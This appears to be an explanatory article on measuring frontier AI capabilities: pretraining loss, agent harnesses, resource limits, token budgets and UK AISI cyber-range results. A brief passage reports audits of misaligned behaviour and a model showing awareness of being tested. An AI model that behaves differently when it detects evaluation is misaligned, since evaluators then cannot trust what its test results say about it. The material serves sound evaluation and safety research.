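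Hardware is more useful for setting an upper limit on training compute. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and that a $10^{27}$ FLOP run would need at least 200,000 of them, which would have used much of the company's capacity for months. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than its predecessor, although earlier GPT releases had each been about a hundred times larger than the one before.

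Guesses about the training compute of Anthropic's models turned out to be too high. In December 2026 its co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, each used less than $10^{26}$ FLOP, and many used far less. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use $10^{26}$ FLOP as a threshold for frontier models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said in the same week that better algorithms had driven most of the recent growth in capability, so total training compute is a weaker indicator of a model's ability than pretraining loss. An evaluator who knew only that a 2026 model used less than $10^{26}$ FLOP could not have concluded that it was behind the frontier.

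### From size to capability

Distillation, which trains a small model on a larger one's output, gives the clearest evidence that size is an unreliable guide to capability. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solved 55.5% of the AIME 2024 maths problems, while GPT-4o, a much larger model by any estimate, solved 9.3%. On the GPQA Diamond science questions, the two scored 49.1% and 49.9%. An evaluator who predicted both results from size would have been badly wrong about the maths.

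A larger model can also do worse on one kind of task while scoring higher overall. You believes that OpenAI considered its GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. Yet on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, GPT-4.5 scored 137 and Claude 3.6 Sonnet scored 132.9.

The effects of later training and test-time compute are harder to separate. Epoch AI notes that heavier RL, more test-time compute and visible reasoning all arrived within a few months. Their combined effect is large, and the best evidence for it comes from an exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic in late 2026.

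### The exchange over perplexity

Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen, before any RL:

$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}).$$

Here $x_i$ is the $i$-th of $N$ tokens and $p$ is the probability the model gave it. A loss of 0.904 corresponds to a typical probability of about 40% for the right token, and a loss of 0.761 to about 47%.

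In November 2026 OpenAI published this number for 13 of its models, measured on the company's own code. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, proposes using it to compare developers and to set limits that no developer would cross until it could monitor its models better. Pachocki argues that a wide range of abilities follows from this number. GPT-3.5, at about 0.99, could hold a conversation, and GPT-4, at about 0.91, could make good use of a chain of thought. The models began producing groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76.

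Anthropic's reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), calls loss an excellent research tool but objects to using it as the basis for a limit. Drawing on Anthropic's own record, the post compares each model's loss with its score on the company's capability index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
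| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Anthropic internal model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The two companies' losses are not comparable, because each company measured loss on its own data, in its own units. The capability scores aren't fully comparable either. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public configuration. That difference could explain part of the 3-point gap between Astra and Fable 5.2.

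GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, but o3 scored 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to RL. A limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. The comparison also shows how far later training can raise a score when the underlying model has hardly improved at predicting text. A test of GPT-4o as released in 2024 would have been a poor guide to what someone could achieve by training its weights further.

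*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to give "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound." Even the lower bound is loose, since GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o1 but a worse score.

Loss predicts scores much better among one developer's recent models. Seven Claude models from 2026 have both a published loss and a score. A straight line fitted to them rises by 5.6 points for each 0.01 drop in loss and typically misses a model's score by about 2 points. But the same line overestimates older models. It predicts about 155 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is 15 points too high, and its prediction for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is 25 points too high. Loss is a good predictor only while the later stages of training stay roughly the same from model to model, and outsiders rarely know whether they have.

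Some of the good fit may be coincidence. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, asks how much of the correlation arises because everything improves over time. Among the seven Claude models, later ones generally had both lower losses and higher scores, so the fit can't show how much knowing a model's loss adds to knowing its date.

### What the acceleration means

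*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis by Cotra and Denain (2026), fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's pretraining loss over time. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. METR also found that capability scores did not speed up by the same factor, so an evaluator can't convert a faster fall in loss directly into a faster rise in ability.

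The cause of the acceleration is in dispute. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research and spare compute at once. If so, the acceleration is partly catch-up and may not last. OpenAI gives a similar explanation. It attributes most of the acceleration to long-term research and investment, and a smaller part to automation, though it says AI has made meaningful design contributions to the newest models.

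Measurement choices could also distort the curve. OpenAI switched tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi mentions a concern that the published figures may not correct for this. Suppose one tokenizer splits a file into 250 tokens and a model's average loss per token is 0.90, for a total of 225. If another model predicts the file equally well but its tokenizer splits it into only 225 tokens, its average loss would be 1.00. That difference is more than three times the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. Dividing the total loss by the file's length in bytes removes the problem. Microsoft avoided it by testing MAI-2 Base with OpenAI's tokenizer on OpenAI's test set, where the model's loss was 0.819, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model.

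Nobody knows the lowest possible loss on OpenAI's code. The fall from 0.90 to 0.76 removed nearly half of the avoidable loss if that minimum is 0.60, but 28% if it is 0.40.

Kaplan also objects to regulators or companies setting limits based on loss. A developer could easily make its loss look worse without weakening the finished product, for example by changing how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining. A cap on pretraining might also push developers towards smaller models with heavier RL, which Kaplan considers riskier. In Anthropic's automated audits of four models that went through later training together, misaligned behaviour decreased with model size, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary because Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested.

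A disclosed loss is useful to evaluators mainly because the developer knows it before RL begins. It could prompt new tests for dangerous abilities, but it doesn't show which abilities to expect. Pachocki writes that nobody could tell in advance what would appear at a given loss, and he expects further "transformative capabilities" at 0.68 to 0.70 without knowing what they will be. OpenAI also measured its loss on code, which is more directly relevant to hacking than to biology. Its unreleased November model reached 0.732, down from Astra's 0.761. This drop is enough reason to treat Astra's hacking and biology results as out of date for the new model, but it doesn't show by how much.

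## Agent harnesses, tools and test environments

Outside evaluators can't inspect a closed model's internals, but they usually choose the harness that runs it. The choice of harness has changed scores by up to 28 points on a test of general assistant tasks and by 36 points on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles, much more than most changes to inference software do. It matters far less on short question-and-answer tests.

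### How a harness can make a capable model fail

On a task with hundreds of steps, a small fault in the harness's loop of requests and tool calls can end the attempt at any step.

The harness needs a rule for when the task is over. If it treats any reply without a tool call as the final answer, a reply that only describes the model's plan ends the attempt. If it waits for the model to call a "submit" tool, a model that solves the task but doesn't call the tool may get no credit.

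If a model learned one file-editing command in training, a harness that requires another may reject a correct repair. A missing tool can hide an ability completely. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let the model execute its own code. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then added others to handle combat and predict the guards' patrols. The standard harness doesn't support code execution, so an evaluator who used only that harness would have missed this ability.

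Long tasks also produce more text than a model can take in at once. The simplest remedy is rolling truncation, which drops the oldest messages. Compaction replaces them with a summary or a shortened version. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on its cyber ranges (practice networks for hacking) when the harness used compaction. But compaction can remove something the model needs later, such as a password it found in the first hour.

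If a harness doesn't retry failed tool calls, a temporary fault can end an attempt. Suppose a task needs 50 tool calls and each has a 1% chance of a temporary failure, such as a dropped connection. If any failure ends the attempt, about 40% of attempts will fail for this reason alone. If the harness retries each failed call once and the failures are independent, this drops to about 0.5%.

Some harnesses also have the model check its answer before submitting it. This helps when the grader expects a bare number and the model has written a full sentence. But the model can also mistakenly reject a correct answer and go back to work on the problem.

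### Lost memory on ARC-AGI-3

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) provides the clearest evidence on memory. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the benchmark's public games with the official harness, which deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. The model could see its recent moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again on every turn.

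OpenAI then kept the reasoning and replaced truncation with compaction. The score rose to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

OpenAI tested its own model on public games, but ARC Prize later found a similar effect on non-public games. This was the 36-point gap described earlier for GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize calls the higher-scoring harness the provider adapter because it uses the developer's own memory features. Across the six reasoning settings, Astra scored 17.5% to 62.7% with the standard harness and 96.7% to 99.9% with the adapter. An evaluator who used only the standard harness would have concluded that Astra needs a lot of reasoning to play these games.

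With the standard harness, Astra unexpectedly did better with reasoning switched off (35.2%) than at the low setting (17.5%), possibly because with reasoning off the model writes out its reasoning in the visible notes, which this harness keeps.

The newer GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% on the adapted setup in November 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. It scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to an ARC Prize figure quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. ARC Prize runs each test only once, but luck is very unlikely to explain a difference of 30 points. The difference between GPT-6 Astra's best runs on the two setups was 37 points. The narrower gap doesn't show that the newer model depends less on its harness, because only the standard score had much room to rise.

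### Interfaces and coding harnesses

Whether a harness can keep a model's reasoning depends partly on which of the developer's interfaces it uses. Many evaluators use the format of OpenAI's older Chat Completions interface because nearly every provider accepts it, so one program can test many models. Epoch AI has collected developers' estimates of how much using this format lowers scores. OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% from its newer Responses interface on SWE-bench Verified, a software-repair test. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reports a difference of 23 percentage points between its own interface and the common format on tau-bench, a customer-service test. Reasoning lost between tool calls is a likely cause, as on ARC-AGI-3. Anthropic supports only some of its features through the common format.

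These developers benefit from higher scores and from steering customers to their own interfaces, but an evaluator can easily check such a claim by running a few dozen tasks through both interfaces.

Changing the whole harness can have a larger effect. On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI found differences of up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale et al., 2025) reports an older, larger difference on the same benchmark, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot.

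### The GAIA experiment

Most comparisons of harnesses combine results from different teams, who may also have used different settings. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran a controlled experiment and registered its predictions in advance. GAIA is a set of 466 assistant tasks that involve browsing the web, reading files and reasoning over several steps. Starace tested five models on 139 questions from the two easier of its three levels, planning three attempts per question for each model in each of three harnesses. Of the 6,255 planned attempts, 5,907 finished without a technical error.

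The first harness, ReAct, is a simple loop in which the model alternates between thinking and acting. The second divides the work among a planner that lists the next steps, an actor that carries them out with tools, and a rater that accepts the answer or sends it back. In the third, the model writes a complete plan without using tools and then carries it out in a fresh conversation.

These are the results for the 86 questions at Level 2, the harder of the two levels. The figures in brackets leave out attempts affected by a software defect.

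| Model | ReAct | Planner, actor and rater | Plan, then execute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 42.6% (50.7%) | 22.5% (24.5%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 62.0% (74.4%) | 59.7% (71.0%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 69.8% (83.7%) | 65.5% (82.4%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% |

The largest gap is 28 points, between Opus's 55.8% with ReAct and its 83.7% with the three-role harness. It appears only when the affected attempts are excluded. The gap is 14 points if those attempts count as failures, and also 14 points on the 80 questions that every combination of model and harness completed at least once.

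The defect is an example of a harness fault. Compaction had removed earlier messages that contained web addresses. When a Claude model then tried to open one of those addresses, Anthropic's service returned an error because the address was no longer in the conversation. This error ended 314 attempts. It never occurred with ReAct, which used a different web tool.

The defect affected 43 of Opus's 258 Level 2 attempts with the three-role harness. If all 43 would otherwise have failed, Opus's true score was 69.8%, and if all would have succeeded, it was 86.4%. The gap therefore lies between 14 and 31 points. The 28-point figure assumes that the 43 lost attempts would have succeeded as often as the others. That is probably too generous, because compaction happens in long attempts, which tend to be on harder questions.

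Two other problems limit how far the result generalises. ReAct had a different web tool from the other two harnesses and no text editor, so comparisons with it can't separate the effect of the loop from that of the tools. Starace also disabled reasoning for every model to save money, although the registered plan was to leave it on. A separate planning step may help less when a model already reasons before it acts, so the gaps between harnesses could be smaller in normal use.

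No harness was best for every model. Planning everything first gave Gemini its highest score and Haiku its lowest. With the affected attempts left out, GPT-5.5 leads with ReAct, Opus with the three-role harness and Gemini with the third harness. Some of these leads are small enough to be due to chance.

### Do stronger models depend less on the harness?

Starace predicted that more capable models would be less sensitive to the harness because they should need less help. The harness's effect differed between models, but not in the predicted direction. With the affected attempts excluded, the gap between the best and worst harness at Level 1 did follow the prediction, at 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus, but at Level 2 the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points.

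One explanation is that strong models have little room to improve on easy questions. In Starace's statistical model, the three-role harness raised Opus's log-odds of success by about 1.2 compared with ReAct. That increase would raise Opus's chance of success from 56% to 81% on a harder question, but only from 95% to 98% on an easier one. Another explanation is that hard tasks draw on abilities that only the stronger model has, and a poor harness keeps it from using them. Starace's data can't distinguish between these explanations.

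The unequal tools may also have contributed. The two planning harnesses had identical tools, so comparing them is fairest. Their Level 2 scores differed by 20 points for Haiku, 2 for Sonnet and 4 for Opus, which mostly supports the original prediction within the Claude family. Gemini is an exception, with a difference of 11 points. Epoch AI also says that harnesses matter most for weaker models.

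The evidence is too mixed to assume that the elicitation gap shrinks as models improve. On ARC-AGI-3, for example, one of the strongest models available in 2026 scored 30 points lower with the standard harness.

### Memory, processors and time limits

An agent can also fail because the computer it works on has too little memory or processing power. In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, Anthropic tested this on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that an agent completes through a command line. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic ran the same Claude model and harness under six settings, from strict enforcement of those amounts to no limit.

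Under strict enforcement, the system shut down a task's container (its isolated computing environment) as soon as it exceeded its resource allowance. Infrastructure errors ended 5.8% of tasks. With three times the recommended resources, the error rate fell to 2.1%, but the success rate did not clearly change, because most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway.

Extra resources beyond the threefold allowance made the test easier. Between that allowance and no limit, errors fell by another 1.6 percentage points, while successes rose by almost 4. The success rate rose by 6 points from the strictest setting to the most generous. One task, for example, requires the agent to fit a Bayesian network. Some models start by installing a large set of Python packages, which works with plenty of memory but crashes under a tight limit before they write any of the solution. Other models write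 the mathematics from scratch and finish within the limit.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where tasks need less memory. Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each and found that five times the baseline memory raised scores by 1.54 points. It advises scepticism about leads of less than 3 points on agentic coding leaderboards unless the resource settings are known to match. It also recommends that benchmarks specify, for each task, both the resources the container is guaranteed and the higher level at which the system shuts it down.

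Anthropic's staff noticed that pass rates also varied with the time of day, probably because the model's service slows down when it is busy, though they did not measure this formally. Slow responses can lower pass rates on tasks with time limits. A developer can reserve hardware for its own tests, but outside evaluators generally can't, which is another reason for them to spread runs over several days.

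Sometimes the environment doesn't work at all. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems when it evaluated its o3 and o4-mini models, because of infrastructure difficulties. If a model solved 70% of those 477, its score on the full set could be anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4%.

### Where the harness matters less

Not every test is sensitive to its setup. Epoch AI found no significant effect when it varied the prompt and randomness settings for gpt-oss on the GPQA-Diamond science questions. The comparison was small, but the result is plausible because each question needs a single reply, with no tools or earlier work to remember, so most of the faults described above can't occur.

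Other evidence suggests that harnesses change scores more than rankings. Starace summarises work by Ndzomga (2026), who compared 33 harnesses and more than 70 model configurations on eight benchmarks. Predictions of a model's exact score got worse when the harness changed, but the ranking stayed stable. This is compatible with the GAIA results, where Haiku came last and Sonnet second to last in every harness, and only the three strongest models changed places. A buyer who wants to rule out weak models can therefore rely on a test with one harness. A stable ranking is less useful for deciding whether a model has crossed a risk threshold, because every model could be scoring well below its ability.

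Starace also cites Gringras (2026), who collected 62,808 results on safety benchmarks from six frontier models in four deployment setups. The harness had little effect when the evaluation format stayed the same, so some apparent harness effects may come from the format. For example, if a harness turns a multiple-choice question into an open one, the score may change even if the loop and the tools make no difference. But Gringras measured how safely models behave, which may need much less planning and memory than breaking into a network or repairing a large program, so the finding is weak evidence about capability on long tasks.

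### A shared harness or the strongest one

The main argument for a shared harness is that it makes comparisons easier to interpret. If two models have the same tools, instructions and budget, a difference in their scores is less likely to come from the skill of whoever set up the test. Epoch AI considers a standard harness such as mini-SWE-agent usually good enough for comparing models.

ARC Prize's further reason is that its benchmark is meant to measure how well a model learns something new, and a clever harness can contain a human's solution. The Decoder describes a test with Duke University in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar ARC-AGI-3 environment with a hand-built harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one, so the higher score is a poor guide to what Opus could do on a new game.

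The same doubt applies to other high scores from custom setups. Strands Agents, which develops an open-source harness, reports 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3 with Claude Opus 5, compared with 30.16% on the official leaderboard. The two scores may come from different sets of games. If the harness is as general as its developer says, the result shows a large elicitation gap. Testing the harness on new games would be much more convincing.

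The argument against a shared harness is that identical conditions can still favour one model. OpenAI trains its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning, so a harness that deletes it handicaps them more than a model that relies on visible notes. According to The Decoder, part of the dispute over GPT-5.6 Sol was whether ARC Prize had accessed it through an older type of interface that lacked features Claude's already had. François Chollet, who created the benchmark, acknowledged that the models might not have been tested on equal terms, and he distinguished general API settings from harnesses built for a particular benchmark.

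That distinction resolves much of the disagreement. Retained reasoning and compaction help with almost any long task and contain no information about the games, so a score obtained with them is good evidence of what the weights can do. If the harness includes a strategy for a particular game, the score reflects both the model and that strategy.

To test whether a model has a dangerous ability, an evaluator needs the strongest general harness available for it, since a measured score is usually only a lower bound. Success with a minimal harness is still strong evidence of the ability, and suggests that someone with little skill could draw it out. OpenAI asks outside evaluators to run its models at least once through Codex, its coding agent, so that they don't rely only on a stripped-down interface. This is sensible for testing what an OpenAI model can do. OpenAI also suggests Codex as a fixed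 harness for comparing different developers' models, which is harder to justify because OpenAI trains and deploys its own models with the memory features that Codex uses.

A reasonable compromise is for the evaluator to choose several harnesses before the test, run every model in each, and report all the scores. In the GAIA experiment, this would have shown that Gemini's lead over GPT-5.5 depended on one harness. Each added harness makes the evaluation more expensive, and the best of several scores will be slightly too high by luck. OpenAI cites METR's time horizons as a good example of this approach. When METR moved to new evaluation software and a larger set of tasks, it retested models under the new setup to keep its estimates comparable.

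ARC Prize now runs both of its harnesses, and its policy is to label each result. Readers still have to check the labels, because its results table lists scores from different harnesses in the same column. GPT-5.6's score of 7.78% comes from the standard harness, while GPT-6's 99.95% comes from the adapter. With the standard harness, GPT-6 scored 62.7%.

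## How the token budget changes measured capability

Even with a good harness, a run ends when the model has used up its token budget. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) found that 69% of 61 published sources of benchmark setups gave no token budget. Without that information, readers can't tell whether a model failed a task or ran out of tokens.

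### Capability curves and runs cut short

A capability curve shows the success rate at each level of spending, which evaluators can count in tokens, money or time. McFadyen and colleagues build it from individual runs. If run $i$ reaches its best score $s_i$ after $\kappa_i$ tokens, its credit after $t$ tokens is

$$S_i(t)=s_i\,\mathbf{1}(\kappa_i\le t),$$

where $\mathbf{1}(\kappa_i\le t)$ is 0 until the run has used $\kappa_i$ tokens and 1 from then on. The curve is the average of $S_i(t)$ over all runs. For example, suppose a model attempts a task ten times with a cap of 10 million tokens, and three runs succeed, after 1, 4 and 9 million tokens. The curve reads 10% at 1 million, 20% at 4 million and 30% at 9 million. A test with a cap of 2 million would have reported 10%.

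This kind of curve can't fall, because a run keeps its best score even if the model later replaces a right answer with a wrong one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer, scores dropped on most benchmarks. The low end of the curve may understate capability. METR (2026) points out that a model may work differently if it knows its budget in advance, so the first million tokens of a long run are not the same as a run planned for a million.

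A run that hits the cap at 10 million tokens shows only that the model would have needed more than 10 million on that attempt, if it could have succeeded at all. Statisticians call this a censored observation, like the survival time of a patient who is still alive when a medical trial ends. *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (2026) applies the idea to agents. If the stopping time $C$ comes before the time to success $T$, the evaluator learns only that $T>C$.

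If every run has the same cap, the success rate up to that cap is still correct, and the data simply contain nothing about larger budgets. Runs that stop early for other reasons need more care. Suppose two of the seven unsuccessful runs in the example crashed at 2 million tokens. Counting them as failures gives a success rate of 30%, and leaving them out gives 37.5%. The Kaplan–Meier method, which medical statisticians use, counts each run for as long as it lasted. One of ten runs succeeded at 1 million tokens, one of the seven still going at 4 million, and one of the remaining six at 9 million, so the estimate is

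$$1-\frac{9}{10}\cdot\frac{6}{7}\cdot\frac{5}{6}\approx 36\%.$$

This is right only if the crashes had nothing to do with how well the runs were going.

Some failures have little to do with the token budget. McFadyen and colleagues ended a run early if the model kept submitting the same answer. In runs where the model received automatic feedback on whether each answer was right, 39% of failed runs on the command-line benchmark TerminalBench had used all their tokens, compared with about 1% on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software repair tasks. A larger budget could therefore turn many of the TerminalBench failures into successes, but almost none of those on SWE-Bench Pro.

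### The UK AI Security Institute's cyber results

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has the most extensive evidence on large budgets. In its narrow cyber tasks, a model must find and exploit a weakness to obtain a hidden piece of text called a flag. McFadyen and colleagues analysed a version in which ten models released between April 2025 and April 2026 each attempted 71 tasks five times, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt and compaction to keep long runs going.

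AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that models solved about 8% of the tasks only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. That is only five or six tasks, but they are the hard ones, which matter most for a risk threshold. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with the security company Irregular, found that each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same amount. Models from November 2025 gained more from large budgets than older models did.

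The budget also changes time horizons, because longer tasks need more tokens and a fixed cap cuts them off first. For the most capable models, AISI's estimate of the 80% horizon rose from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task to 14 hours with 50 million. For one recent model, the estimate rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

The 14-hour estimate is less certain than the 4-hour one because it extends the fitted curve beyond the longest task in the suite. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this task takes 12 hours and that only six tasks take eight hours or more. The large increase is still credible, because the rise from 40 minutes to 4 hours falls well within the range of task lengths.

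Newer models gain more from extra tokens, so the budget also affects how fast progress appears to be. For models released over the past year, AISI's trend line was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If horizons doubled every four months at the smaller budget, they would double about every two and a half months at the larger one.

AISI keeps the 2.5-million-token cap for its regular trend estimates even though it says the cap understates what models can do. Without the cap, the best models fail too rarely for AISI to fit a horizon. With the cap, GPT-5.5 succeeded every time on five of the six longest tasks, and without it, the model did so on the sixth too. The cap makes the test harder while keeping models comparable, but the resulting horizons are poor estimates of what a well-funded attacker could achieve.

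### Longer attacks on the cyber ranges

AISI has also tested models on two cyber ranges with up to 100 million tokens per run. The Last Ones is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Cooling Tower involves industrial control systems. No model completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens, so an evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have recorded a 0% success rate on it for every model.

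AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the Anthropic model completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, averaged 22 steps, and was still making progress at 100 million tokens. A later version of the model completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. For some of the older models, AISI ran 15 attempts up to 10 million tokens but only 5 up to 100 million, so their results above 10 million tokens are less reliable.

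Even 100 million tokens may soon be a modest budget. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder range with stronger defences and no planted route in. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median run used 73.1 million tokens, so at least half of these runs would have failed under a cap of 50 million. The earlier GPT-6 Astra solved the range in every completed run, but if the unfinished runs were the ones going badly, leaving them out makes its success rate look too high.

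### Where more tokens add little

McFadyen and colleagues also ran six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, letting the models submit many answers in each run. The gains below are the increases in score from each benchmark's usual budget, or the top of its usual range, to a much larger one.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain |
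|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The token budget also matters on the two software benchmarks, despite the small gains there. AISI reports a gain of about 25% on them between 1 and 10 million tokens, so the usual budgets already capture most of the benefit.

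HealthBench is the exception. All six models levelled off within 16,000 tokens, and giving them more than 600 times as many tokens made almost no difference. The models had no tools for this test, so they couldn't check their answers the way a programmer can by running code. They may also have lacked the medical knowledge, or the language model that graded the answers may have missed improvements. McFadyen and colleagues couldn't tell these explanations apart.

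Some cyber results also barely change with a larger token budget. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), a joint international exercise, found that a much larger budget gave one unnamed model negligible gains on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks. A model that lacks the skills for a task will spend extra tokens without making progress.

### One long attempt or many short ones

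An evaluator can spend a token budget on one long run or split it among several shorter ones. If a model solves a task on 5% of independent attempts, the pass@k formula gives a 40% chance of at least one success in 10 attempts and a 92% chance in 50.

Correlation between attempts lowers these figures. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove that the independent formula is an upper bound for a given average success rate. They measure the correlation $\rho$ between the results of two attempts, which is 0 if the attempts are independent and 1 if they always succeed or fail together. If success rates vary according to a beta distribution (a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1) with average $s$, the chance that all $n$ attempts fail is

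$$\prod_{i=0}^{n-1}\frac{\beta+i}{\alpha+\beta+i},\qquad \alpha=s\left(\tfrac{1}{\rho}-1\right),\quad \beta=(1-s)\left(\tfrac{1}{\rho}-1\right).$$

With an average success rate of 5%, this gives the following chances of at least one success.

| Attempts | Independent | $\rho=0.1$ | $\rho=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 30% | 14% |
| 20 | 64% | 42% | 17% |
| 50 | 92% | 58% | 20% |

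Which column applies depends on whether the 5% is a success rate on one task or an average over a benchmark. A model that succeeds on 5% of attempts at one task will probably succeed at least once in fifty tries. If 5% is its benchmark average, it may solve one task in twenty every time and the rest never, and fifty tries would then gain nothing. When Bay and Yearick analysed a small Llama model's repeated attempts at the same maths problem, the correlation was close to zero. Across whole maths benchmarks it was 0.41 to 0.61, because some problems were easy and others nearly impossible. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows that success over a benchmark climbs slowly with more attempts, as a power law, when many tasks have success rates close to zero.

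Agents may also repeat their own mistakes. In *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), a benchmark of real software vulnerabilities, agents that failed a task once overwhelmingly failed it again. Giving agents feedback from the earlier run raised success rates by 5 to 7 percentage points, which suggests that some of the repeated failures came from bad habits rather than a lack of ability.

Someone also has to recognise which attempt succeeded. Bay and Yearick studied data in which a small model answered 500 maths problems 256 times each. At least one answer was right on 88% of the problems, but the most common answer was right on only 45%. An attacker who gets into a system knows that the attempt worked, so the higher figure is relevant there, while the lower figure is more realistic for advice that is hard to check.

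Splitting the token budget among several runs helped most on short questions. When McFadyen and colleagues divided 5 million tokens among ten runs, the success rate on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 42% to 61%. On HealthBench, the share of conversations scoring at least about 0.38 rose from 50% to 78%, although a single long run had gained almost nothing. The models could therefore give better answers, but a user would need to know which of the ten was best. On FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro, splitting added less than 3 percentage points, and the three newest models did worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs than with one long run.

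### Unknown reasoning effort

A token budget for the whole task does not set how much the model reasons before each action. McFadyen and colleagues used a high effort setting and allowed up to 16,000 reasoning tokens per request. An outsider testing a closed model often knows only the name of a setting, such as "high", which can mean different amounts of reasoning in different models.

Suppose two models each get a million tokens. If one writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning before each action and the other writes 20,000, the first can take at most 500 actions and the second at most 50. The second model may fail a long task because it runs out of tokens, while the first may fail a puzzle that needs a few careful moves because it reasons too little.

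Comparisons between models at the same token budget are less accurate if a service doesn't report hidden reasoning tokens. For example, if each doubling of the budget adds 4 points and one model uses four times as many tokens as its service reports, its score will be 8 points higher than it would be at the reported budget.

Evaluators also differ in whether they count the earlier conversation that a service reuses through prefix caching toward the token budget. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) includes this cached text in its budget of 100 million tokens per task. On a logarithmic scale, leaving it out would shift a model's curve sideways without changing its shape. If one model's curve includes cached text and another's doesn't, comparing them could therefore put the wrong model ahead.

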